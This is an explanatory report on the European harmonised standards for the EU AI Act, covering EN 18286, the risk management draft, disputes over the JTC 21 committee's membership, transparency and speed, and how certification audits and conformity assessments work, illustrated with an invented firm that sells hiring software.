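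The presumption of conformity under Article 40 may not cover Article 17. When the European Commission requested the standards, it described the presumption as applying to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The draft is inconsistent because its clause on essential requirements lists only the subjects of Articles 9 to 15, but Annex ZA puts Article 17 under the heading "Essential Requirements". Smith wrote before the citation that compliance would "hopefully" confer the presumption for Article 17. By citing EN 18286, the Commission has shown that it regards the standard as suitable for its purpose, and authorities will probably treat conforming providers accordingly. A lawyer for someone harmed by a conforming provider's system might still argue that the presumption doesn't extend to Article 17.

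### One duty from the law to the evidence

Article 17(1)(d), for example, requires the provider to have procedures for examining, testing and validating a high-risk system before, during and after its development, and to specify how often it will carry them out. The table traces this duty to the hiring firm's files. The last two rows are invented.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(d) | Procedures for examination, testing and validation, and their frequency |
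| Clause 8.4 of the draft | Documented test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, with reproducible methods and limits for accepting the results. The provider must also keep written results and conclusions, and finish validation before the system goes on the market |
| The provider's document | A plan for testing every release on the applications of 1,000 women and 1,000 men whom recruiters consider equally qualified. The shortlisting rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men |
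| Evidence for the auditor | The approved plan, dated 2 March. Test results for version 4.1, dated 20 March, with 246 women and 300 men on the shortlist. Approval for release, dated 24 March |

The women's rate is 24.6% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 82%, so version 4.1 passes. The auditor can confirm that the firm set the limit before it ran the test, that customers are using the version it tested, and that the release came after the test. If the firm has kept the applications, the auditor can ask it to rerun the test and check whether the results match. A plan without a limit would be a nonconformity, and so would a release in the middle of March.

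The draft clause improves on Article 17(1)(d) of the law, which requires test procedures but includes no criterion for passing. The draft requires "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results, and test conditions precise enough to repeat the test, so two auditors with the same file should reach the same verdict.

The draft also requires action when a system fails. If the ratio had been 74%, the firm would have had to record the action needed. Under the clause on nonconformities, it would have had to find the cause of the problem, check whether its other products had the same problem, take corrective action proportionate to its severity, and review whether that action worked.

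But the firm chose the 80% limit itself, and the same software would fail with a limit of 90%. The firm also chooses the size of the test, which affects how reliable the result is. If the true ratio were 75%, a test on 1,000 women and 1,000 men with these shortlisting rates would still produce a pass about one time in five. The firm also decides how often to repeat the validation.

An auditor who thinks 80% is too low has a somewhat stronger position under the draft than under ISO/IEC 42001. The draft requires the provider to translate each legal requirement into explicit, complete, unambiguous and verifiable features of the system. The auditor can therefore ask why a ratio of 80% is enough to satisfy the law, and management's approval would be a poor answer. If the provider gives a better answer, though, the draft contains no figure that the auditor could use to contradict it. That figure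 would have to come from a law, a court, or one of the standards on subjects such as bias and accuracy.

### Conforming firms and harmful systems

The main objection to auditing organisations is that a firm can meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system. The hiring firm could do so without being dishonest. Its plan, results and approval would all meet the requirements, but its test compares women with men, so it would not detect that the software gives low ranks to people over 55 or to applicants with foreign degrees.

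Some of the publicity for EN 18286 invites this objection. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "This standard changes everything", and its *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The second article describes the standard better when it refers to translating legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified", because verifying the process of testing for bias doesn't establish that the software is unbiased.

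Defenders of management systems can reply that good processes make harm less likely and easier to correct. The European draft supports this argument better than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because its duties continue after the sale. The provider must collect information from deployers, logs and complaints, look for risks it had not foreseen, and act when risks are no longer acceptable. If older applicants complained, the hiring firm would have to investigate. The draft also treats the management system as effective only when the AI systems it covers meet the applicable requirements, including the protection of fundamental rights. An auditor who learned that the software discriminated by age could therefore question the whole management system, even if its files were in order.

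This reply depends on somebody finding the problem. Rejected applicants seldom know how the software ranked other people, so they may not complain. The provider decides what to monitor, and if it overlooked age when it wrote its test plan, it may overlook age again here.

A second reply is that the assessment the law requires covers more than the quality management system. Some products, such as medical devices, already need an independent assessment under other EU laws. For AI in these products, BSI (2026), the British standards body and certification company, says the assessment also includes a review of the technical documentation and verification of the AI models and datasets. An assessor who examines the data has a fair chance of noticing that it contains hardly any older applicants or patients.

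This reply is much weaker for hiring software. Smith explains that providers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems, and that the Act's own procedure for notified bodies is for biometric identification. A provider of hiring software would check its own quality system and technical documentation, and no outsider would need to look at the model before it went on sale. An external audit against EN 18286 would add an independent review of the provider's processes, but the provider would still choose the tests.

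The objection seems right about what a certificate can show, and the replies are right that the certificate isn't the only safeguard. The gap is widest when a provider assesses itself and no product standard sets the limits, as is now the case for the hiring firm. Conforming to EN 18286 also doesn't protect the firm if its software proves discriminatory. An authority investigating the software could run its own comparison by age, and would probably start by asking for the test plan to see which groups the firm had left out.

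## Settling disputes in the committee

JTC 21 has had to decide how a standard should deal with possible violations of fundamental rights, such as a hiring system that ranks older applicants lower, and how specific its clauses should be. Campaigners, trade unionists and some of the committee's own project leaders have objected to its membership, secrecy or haste. CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's working documents private, so the public record of these disputes consists mainly of published drafts, a newsletter, official letters and a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

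### Can harm to a right be a risk?

Engineers usually manage the risks of a machine by estimating how likely it is to injure someone and how badly, reducing that risk, and deciding whether what remains is acceptable. The AI Act extends this approach by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights together with risks to health and safety.

The main objection to this is that rights are legal limits, not quantities, so an employer can't defend discrimination by showing that it is rare. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans torture without exception and allows the law to restrict other rights only where this is necessary and proportionate.

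A total can also hide who is harmed. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs, and 500 of them have a disability. Program A wrongly rejects 200 applicants, spread evenly across all groups. Program B wrongly rejects 100, all of them disabled. If every wrongful rejection counts equally, B has half the risk of A. But a disabled applicant has a 2% chance of wrongful rejection under A and a 20% chance under B, so B looks far more like unlawful discrimination.

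On the other side, a provider has to decide what to test and fix before anyone's rights have been violated, which it can hardly do without estimating what might go wrong. Estimating the risk separately for each group would expose the problem with program B. Human rights organisations use similar methods. ETUC describes a guide to assessing effects on fundamental rights, published in December 2025 by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Under the guide, organisations deliberate on the severity and likelihood of negative impacts and involve the people who might be affected.

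How to estimate risks therefore seems less controversial than who decides which risks are acceptable. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, leaves that decision to the provider. The draft, which went out for enquiry in May 2026, is based on "product-safety-focused risk management", according to its introduction, and takes some of its vocabulary from the risk management standard for medical devices. The provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and keeps monitoring them after the system goes on sale.

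According to its scope, the draft requires objective criteria for acceptability "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A hiring firm would therefore decide for itself how much risk of discrimination to accept. But the firm would have less freedom than under ISO/IEC 42001, because the draft is not intended for risks to the organisation itself.

The draft also has an annex on fundamental rights. One part covers variation in how rights are protected, and another covers setting acceptability criteria for "interferences" with them. In human rights law, an interference is an act that restricts a right, and whoever is responsible must justify it. Setting criteria for interferences is closer to the legal test than a score from 1 to 5 would be. But the annex is informative, so an auditor couldn't fail a firm for ignoring it.

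The definition of a serious incident, which the draft copies from the Act, treats rights differently. It includes any infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, whether or not the harm is severe. A firm could therefore follow the risk process correctly, accept a low probability of discrimination before selling a system, and later have to report a serious incident if that discrimination occurs. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since nobody can know in advance exactly what a system will do.

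The standard would address much of the objection if it also required providers to estimate the risk separately for each group that discrimination law protects, and to give a legal justification for any interference they accept. An auditor could check for both without a number for acceptable discrimination. The draft's critics would probably still want affected people to have a say.

### How specific, and whose text?

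The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) dates the European Commission's first request for standards to May 2023. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so the request referred to the Commission's proposal for it. JTC 21 therefore had to start writing detailed requirements while legislators were still changing the general ones. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 with one based on the final Act.

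Committee members who prefer general clauses can argue that the same standard has to work for a hiring program and a medical device, and for firms of very different sizes. They can add that detailed test methods may go out of date within a few years. Members who prefer specific clauses can reply that providers follow a harmonised standard to find out what the law expects, so a clause as general as the law gives providers and auditors little help.

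In February 2025, the European Commission had about a dozen officials review every draft in progress. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, the main problems were the "level of granularity" of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The reply doesn't specify whether the requirements were too general or too detailed, but too general seems more likely, because the officials used the checklist that counts arbitrary choices and unreproducible tests as faults.

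The drafts were still not fully consistent in May 2026. The risk management draft lists prEN 18229-1 as a normative reference, under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". But by the time prEN 18229-1 went out for enquiry that month, the committee had moved transparency and human oversight into separate documents. A provider who followed the reference to learn about human oversight would find a standard on logging. The committee can easily correct the reference before publication, but the error shows how a change to one draft can leave a gap in another.

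The risk management draft is a compromise on specificity. It describes the steps in detail, with separate clauses on topics such as test plans, real-world testing and the order in which to choose controls, but it doesn't set the result a provider must reach. Its introduction states that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems, so a later standard could cover hiring software alone.

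The committee also had to choose between adopting international standards and writing its own. A company that sells in Europe, Japan and the United States would prefer to follow one standard everywhere, and adopting a finished ISO/IEC text saves years of work. However, countries outside the EU help write those texts and have no reason to base them on the AI Act. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management because it differed too much from the Act.

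JTC 21 has ended up with a mixture, as ETUC's newsletters and the drafts show.

| Subject | Approach |
|---|---|
| Quality management | A European standard, EN 18286 |
| Risk management | A European draft, prEN 18228, with many definitions taken from ISO and IEC |
| Bias, and the quality of datasets | European drafts, prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 |
| Logging | An international draft developed in parallel with ISO/IEC, plus a European draft that refers to it |
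| Evaluating systems that process human language | An international draft developed in parallel with ISO/IEC |

The division seems reasonable, because engineers in different countries can agree on the structure of a log entry without agreeing on which harms are acceptable. A standard on bias or risk, however, depends heavily on the law.

European standards take much of their vocabulary from international ones, and drafters have to adapt wording they take from the EU AI Act to the conventions of standards. The Act defines an AI system partly by what it "may" do, but prEN 18228 uses "can" because "may" gives permission in a standard.

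ETUC says that CEN and CENELEC also put ISO/IEC 42001 itself out for enquiry until 12 February 2026, with the aim of adopting it as a European standard, but not as a harmonised standard for the Act. If they do, buyers could be confused, because firms could choose between two European management system standards for AI, only one of which was written to give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who is in the room?

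Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that complained about JTC 21, classified 56% of the experts working on AI in France's national standards body as representing corporate interests, along with 50% in the UK's and 58% in the Netherlands' (Euronews, 2025). An unsigned article, *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, reports that 23 people in the group's sample (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society.

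JTC 21's own questionnaire, which its task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, seems to contradict this.

| Count | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, national bodies | Experts on AI in France, the UK and the Netherlands | 56%, 50% and 58% corporate |
| Corporate Europe Observatory, sample | About 144 people, judging by the percentages | 16% academia, 9% civil society |
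| JTC 21 questionnaire | 146 people who answered, out of 195 who were eligible | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or "independents" |

Both sets of figures can be accurate, partly because they cover different people. The national committees send experts to JTC 21, but a committee with a corporate majority can still send an academic. The questionnaire also missed 49 eligible people, and ETUC acknowledges in its newsletter that the respondents may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents, the smallest possible majority, were from outside industry, the non-industry share of all 195 eligible people could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on the other 49.

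The campaign group's figures and the questionnaire also use different categories. Academia and civil society made up a quarter of the campaign group's sample, while the questionnaire's majority includes those groups plus public authorities and independents. The number of independents matters a great deal, because the same consultant could count as "independent" in the questionnaire and "corporate" in the campaign group's figures.

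A fair account of the figures gives the population, date and categories for each one and lists independents separately. The available numbers don't establish whether industry has a majority in JTC 21.

Having a majority of experts on a committee would not guarantee control, because national bodies cast the votes. EU law gives a formal role to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, but they don't vote. In slides published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC, the trade union organisation, says it can try to influence votes through the national bodies but does not have 34 experts, one for each CEN-CENELEC member. It can also submit a formal opinion, which it calls "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". ETUC adds that only professional standards writers can afford to take part.

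The Commission replies that EU funding covers most of the four organisations' costs. On average it provides €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental organisation and €366,000 to ETUC, while the small business organisation received €1.65 million. These sums are for all their standards work, not just AI. ETUC's grant would pay for a handful of specialists at most, and they would also have to follow standards in other areas, such as machinery.

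Some of these organisations do have influence, though. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since it began, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

The Commission also defends industry's role, because companies have the expertise needed to translate the law into technical requirements and are the main users of the results. It rejects the campaign group's proposal to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

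This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against a disclosure rule like IEEE's, which wouldn't exclude anyone.

### Closed meetings and paid standards

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part in the work. Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing, without consent, who provided information that isn't in the official minutes or which organisation that person belongs to. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether such secrecy allowed democratic control, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle and cited the same code of conduct as evidence.

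The finished standards are for sale. That would be normal for a purely private document, but two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as private.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. It relied partly on the European Commission's duty to monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts. The Commission later issued guidance on these checks. It also moved its citations of standards from the communications section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

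In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards had legal effects and people must have free access to the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend this reasoning from finished standards to how they are written. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on quality and risk management. The Commission answered in August that the department responsible didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Yet five of the officials who supervise the Act can log in to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. Being able to open a document may be legally different from holding it, but that distinction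 doesn't help anyone who wants to read the minutes.

The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 (case 2025/1974/MIK). The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September and asked to inspect the Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025).

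A draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished version in the Official Journal. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission therefore concluded that drafts, agendas, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that the 2024 judgment does not require their disclosure. It added that it had to refuse to release them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also pointed to existing safeguards, such as the public enquiry and the procedure for objecting to a cited standard.

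The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president dated 30 April 2026, identifies a weakness in this argument. The Court ruled on finished and approved standards. It took no position on minutes or lists of participants, so the judgment neither requires nor rules out their disclosure.

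Keeping committee discussions confidential may make it easier for experts to abandon a position, because their employers can't read about it, and consensus depends on people giving way. But by the time a standard has legal effect, the choices in it are settled, and the public can read the result without learning who argued for it. Publishing a list of members and their employers would solve part of this problem without revealing what anyone had said.

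The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it noted the Commission's efforts to involve civil society. But the Ombudsman also stressed the importance of transparency and suggested several ways to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman's office announced these suggestions on 27 November.

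The campaign group therefore lost on the formal finding but gained some support for its main demand. It couldn't have gained much more from this procedure, because the Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, not private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC, and the Commission can ignore the Ombudsman's suggestions.

Legislation could do more, and in 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new requirements on transparency and inclusivity among the proposal's main elements. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which supports open technology and welcomes the proposal. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

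Following the 2024 judgment, the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited in October 2026, so a five-person company could ask the Commission for the text instead of buying it. Disclosure on request is still more limited than free publication, and CEN and CENELEC maintain that their copyright and sales policy applies in principle, subject to the judgment.

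The issue also affects the choice between European and international standards. ISO and IEC sell their standards too, so they may be less willing to let the EU use one in its legislation if the Commission then has to make it available for free. Adach lists this among the problems that led to the proposed reform.

### Speed against consensus

The Commission's 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. That month, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warned of delays and expected drafts to enter public consultation one after another over the summer. The first, on quality management, did not go out until the end of October, by which time the Commission was calling the standards "long-overdue", according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

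A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives three reasons for the delay: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus among many interests takes time, and many of the experts had never written a standard before. The last two result partly from the committee's openness, since each additional group makes the discussion more representative but also adds people who have to learn the rules and agree to the text.

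CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which supervise all their committees, intervened twice. On 30 September 2025 they paused new JTC 21 projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. Then, at a meeting on 14–16 October, they adopted what CEN and CENELEC (2025) called an exceptional package of measures, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

One measure was a request for JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. The other measure allowed a draft that passed its enquiry vote to go straight to publication without the usual formal vote.

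Skipping the last vote resembles a shortcut that ISO and IEC have for drafts that need no technical change. The bigger concession in the October decision was that, if a draft passed and skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A national body could therefore vote in favour, point out a serious error, and still see the error published with legal effect.

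Project leaders of several AI standards wrote to CEN and CENELEC to object, mainly to the drafting groups. They argued that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, and they asked for a return to consensus (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and meant to deliver the standards on time (MLex, *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say*, 2025). They also emphasised that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

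The objection has some merit. By the time of the enquiry, a draft already has a structure and definitions, and commenters usually have to argue within them. A small group that writes the draft therefore has more influence than its formal powers suggest. But the law was due to apply within ten months, and the ordinary process had produced its first draft ready for a vote by national bodies only that week.

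In practice, the working groups seem to have kept much of their role. ETUC reported in November 2025 that JTC 21's chair had prepared a plan that took the experts' concerns into account. In January 2026, one working group spent four days on change requests for two drafts, and another held a three-day workshop on the drafts about bias and datasets.

EN 18286 needed a formal vote because its draft failed the enquiry vote. The working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, but when the enquiry closed in January 2026, too few national members had voted for it, and it also fell short on the count that weights members by population. National bodies and other participants submitted 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to each, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss the disputed ones. The revised text then went to a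 formal vote.

This outcome supports the people who defended the full process. Experts who had worked together for years had all accepted a draft that too few countries would approve. If slightly more countries had voted yes, CEN and CENELEC could have published it and left the 1,288 comments for later. Revising the draft and voting again took less than five months, which seems a short delay for a standard with legal effect.

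The wider plan fell behind again. EN 18286 was ready by the last quarter of 2026, but the standards on risk management and logging only entered public enquiry in May, and the one on transparency was still a draft in November. The delayed standards would specify what a provider's system has to do, whereas EN 18286 mostly concerns how the provider is organised.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards |
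| 30 April 2025 | The original deadline passes |
| 14–16 October 2025 | The technical boards adopt the acceleration measures |
| 30 October 2025 | The quality management draft is the first to enter public enquiry |
| January 2026 | The draft fails its enquiry vote |
| May 2026 | The risk management and logging drafts enter public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote on EN 18286 closes |
| August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk rules |
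| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

The EU then changed the law's timetable to fit the standards. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the presentation published by the Council projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of that year. Providers would have had to comply without the standards meant to explain how. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in categories such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys.

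Postponement spares companies from guessing what the law requires and then redoing the work when a standard appears. But job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection because private organisations missed a deadline. Postponement also gives companies that want the rules to start later less reason to help the committee finish. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone delayed the work on purpose, but this would be hard to tell because the minutes are closed.

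If the remaining standards are late again, the Commission could adopt common specifications instead, but in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

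## Checking conformity

A firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body to check that it conforms to the standard, while the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own conformity. The invented firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could go through both.

### The certification audit

ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* to assess certification bodies. This checklist sets out requirements from both standards.

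The firm first proposes a scope, meaning the activities it wants certified. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025) advises firms to specify their role (for example, whether they develop AI or only use it), the activities and their boundaries, and the statement of applicability, which lists the firm's chosen controls. The certification body must check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

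The scope of a certificate can still be narrow. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a single department can count as the organisation. The hiring firm could therefore certify the team that builds its ranking software and leave out the team that analyses video interviews. The firm must not imply that the certificate covers both, but a customer who sees only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a website can't tell which teams it covers.

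Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the firm will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do their work without it, the audit can't take place until the firm arranges access.

Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditor reads the AI policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and internal audit records to check whether the management system is complete on paper and ready for the main audit. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, says this stage takes one or two days. The auditor also warns the firm about anything that could become a nonconformity, such as the hiring firm's exclusion of the control on event logs, so the firm can correct it before stage 2.

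In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and examines records to check whether the firm follows its own policies and procedures. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification body's guide for clients, adds that the firm must already have completed at least one internal audit and one management review. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* estimates that stage 2 takes three to nine days or more, while Sigman estimates one to three weeks.

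The auditor must link each nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe the evidence. LRQA classifies a nonconformity as major if part of the management system is missing or has failed, or if there is significant doubt that the firm can meet its objectives or legal requirements. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet had a significant effect. If one of the hiring firm's releases had no test results, an auditor would probably call this minor, but it would be major if the firm had never tested any release.

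For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the firm's plan for correcting it. For a major one, it must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. The auditor can't tell the firm how to correct a nonconformity, because that would be consulting.

Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certificate identifies the scope and the version of the statement of applicability, and it must make clear that the firm can't use it to label products.

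Sigman, who works for the audit firm Schellman, explains that accrediting a certification body involves watching one of its audits, reviewing its procedures, and reassessing it every year. He also says that before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 had appeared, one organisation claimed to be the first to be certified.

Surveillance audits take place at least once a calendar year, except in recertification years, and the first must come within 12 months of the certification decision. LRQA normally visits every six months. Surveillance audits can be partial, but they always cover internal audits, management review, complaints, changes, and the firm's response to earlier nonconformities. The certification body can also visit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint. If the firm persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, the certification body must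 suspend the certificate. If the firm still doesn't fix the problem, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

Recertification covers the whole management system again and should finish before the old certificate expires. It doesn't need to include a new stage 1 audit unless the firm or its circumstances have changed significantly.

AI software can change a lot in the year between visits. The firm must promptly report matters that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or a major change to its processes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't list a new ranking model among its examples, so the firm might replace the model a week after the audit and not report it until the next visit.

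### What auditors sample and what they never test

| Subject | What the certification audit does |
|---|---|
| Clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | Covers all of them in the initial audit |
| Controls the firm has selected | Checks them in the initial audit, then a sample at each surveillance audit |
| Records, such as test results and complaints | Examines a sample |
| Offices that do the same work | May visit a sample |
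| The AI system's outputs | Does not have to test them |
| Compliance with the law | Checks that the firm has a system for meeting legal requirements, but not whether it obeys every law |

LRQA applies the term "functional testing" to documentation, controls, committees and procedures. An auditor might, for example, watch the hiring firm rerun its comparison of women and men, but the audit rules don't require the auditor to submit invented applications and see whom the software rejects.

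Sampling can also miss failures in the firm's records. If the firm made 40 releases in a year and four have no test results, an auditor who picks five at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. Picking ten would reduce this to 30%. The audit report must therefore include a disclaimer about sampling, and LRQA warns clients that an area without findings may still have problems.

Sampling is defensible because the auditor wants to know whether the firm's process works, and checking every file would cost far more. But sampling is harder to defend where a single failure could do great harm, so the auditor should choose some of the sample by risk. At the hiring firm, that could mean checking every release that changed the ranking model and only a few that changed screen colours.

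### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. The newer standard supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, under which each certification body would otherwise decide what an AI auditor should know.

Each auditor now needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more on AI systems
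- at least 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

Every auditor must understand AI, but the team can divide the more specialised technical knowledge among its members. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people to the part of the management system that failed. If the software rejected nearly all applicants over 55, for example, the auditors should be able to trace this to a test plan that ignored age.

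One year of AI-related experience seems modest for that task. It should be enough to recognise a missing test report, but an auditor may need much more to notice that a complete report is based on the wrong test. The team can bring in a technical expert, though the expert can't act as an auditor. Team leaders may also count three information security audits in place of three AI management system audits for up to two years after the year of publication.

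The second addition is a stricter ban on consulting. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already prohibits certification bodies from offering management system consultancy. ISO specifies that they can't advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They also can't carry out a client's internal audits, even under the name "inspections". They can still teach public courses, as long as the content is generic.

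This stops a certification body from auditing its own advice. But the firm under audit still chooses and pays the certification body, which is a more basic conflict of interest. The certification body must show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but it knows that a dissatisfied client can go elsewhere.

The third addition is a set of rules for how long an audit should take. Without a minimum, certification bodies could compete on price by doing less work.

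### A worked example of audit time

The calculation starts with the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. These are some of them, in auditor days:

| People | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
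| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

An AI producer is responsible for the whole life cycle, from design to deployment. Suppose the hiring firm is a producer with 20 full-time developers and testers, five full-time contractors, and six IT and compliance staff who spend half their time on AI. Part-timers count in proportion to their hours, so the total is 20 + 5 + 3 = 28 people, which gives a base time of 8.5 auditor days.

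The certification body then adjusts this figure. NSAI, the Irish standards and certification body, scores factors such as regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive or high-risk uses and dependence on third parties, and converts the scores into percentages, which it doesn't publish on its website. If the hiring firm's use of AI in recruitment hypothetically added 20%, the audit would take 8.5 × 1.2 = 10.2 days.

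According to the contents list of ISO's final draft, the annex to ISO/IEC 42006 has separate rules for surveillance and recertification. Certification bodies generally allow about a third of the initial audit time for each surveillance audit and two-thirds for recertification under comparable standards on quality and environmental management. On that basis, the hiring firm could expect about 3.4 days for each surveillance audit and 6.8 days for recertification.

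At eight hours a day, the auditors would have 82 hours for the initial audit. If they spent all of it on the 38 controls in Annex A, they would have just over two hours for each, with no time left for the main clauses, meetings or the report. That is enough time to read a test plan and compare some dates, but hardly enough to investigate how a model treats different groups.

The choice of role affects the result too. If the hiring firm also used AI to screen its own applicants, it would have several roles and a base time of 11.5 days. But Sensiba says that a firm with several roles can instead use the single role with the higher value, which would return the base time to 8.5 days. A firm comparing quotes would have reason to prefer the shorter time.

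### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act sets the procedure for checking a high-risk system before it goes on the market.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | How harmonised standards change this |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as recognising people at a distance | The provider or a notified body | The provider can choose self-assessment only if it has applied the relevant standards or common specifications |
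| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider | They don't change who assesses the system |
| Products under certain other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | They can allow self-assessment if the product law has that option |

The hiring firm is in the second group, so it follows the internal control procedure in the European Commission's *Article 43*. It must check its own quality management system and technical documentation, and verify that its design and development process matches the documentation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. Applying a harmonised standard would give the firm a presumption of conformity, but it could assess itself without applying one.

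Standards make much more difference for biometric systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* reproduces the rule that a provider that has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where applicable, can choose between internal control and a notified body. The provider must use a notified body if it has applied them only in part or if the necessary standards and common specifications don't exist. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

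Following EN 18286 doesn't qualify a provider of biometric software for self-assessment, because the standard covers quality management and the self-assessment rule concerns requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight. If the high-risk rules applied today, the provider would therefore need a notified body. The rules don't apply until December 2027, so standards bodies have some time to produce the missing standards.

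A detailed standard makes self-assessment more reliable because it leaves the provider fewer judgements to make. But a provider can still misapply a precise test, and if the standard lets providers choose their own thresholds, an outsider should arguably review those choices.

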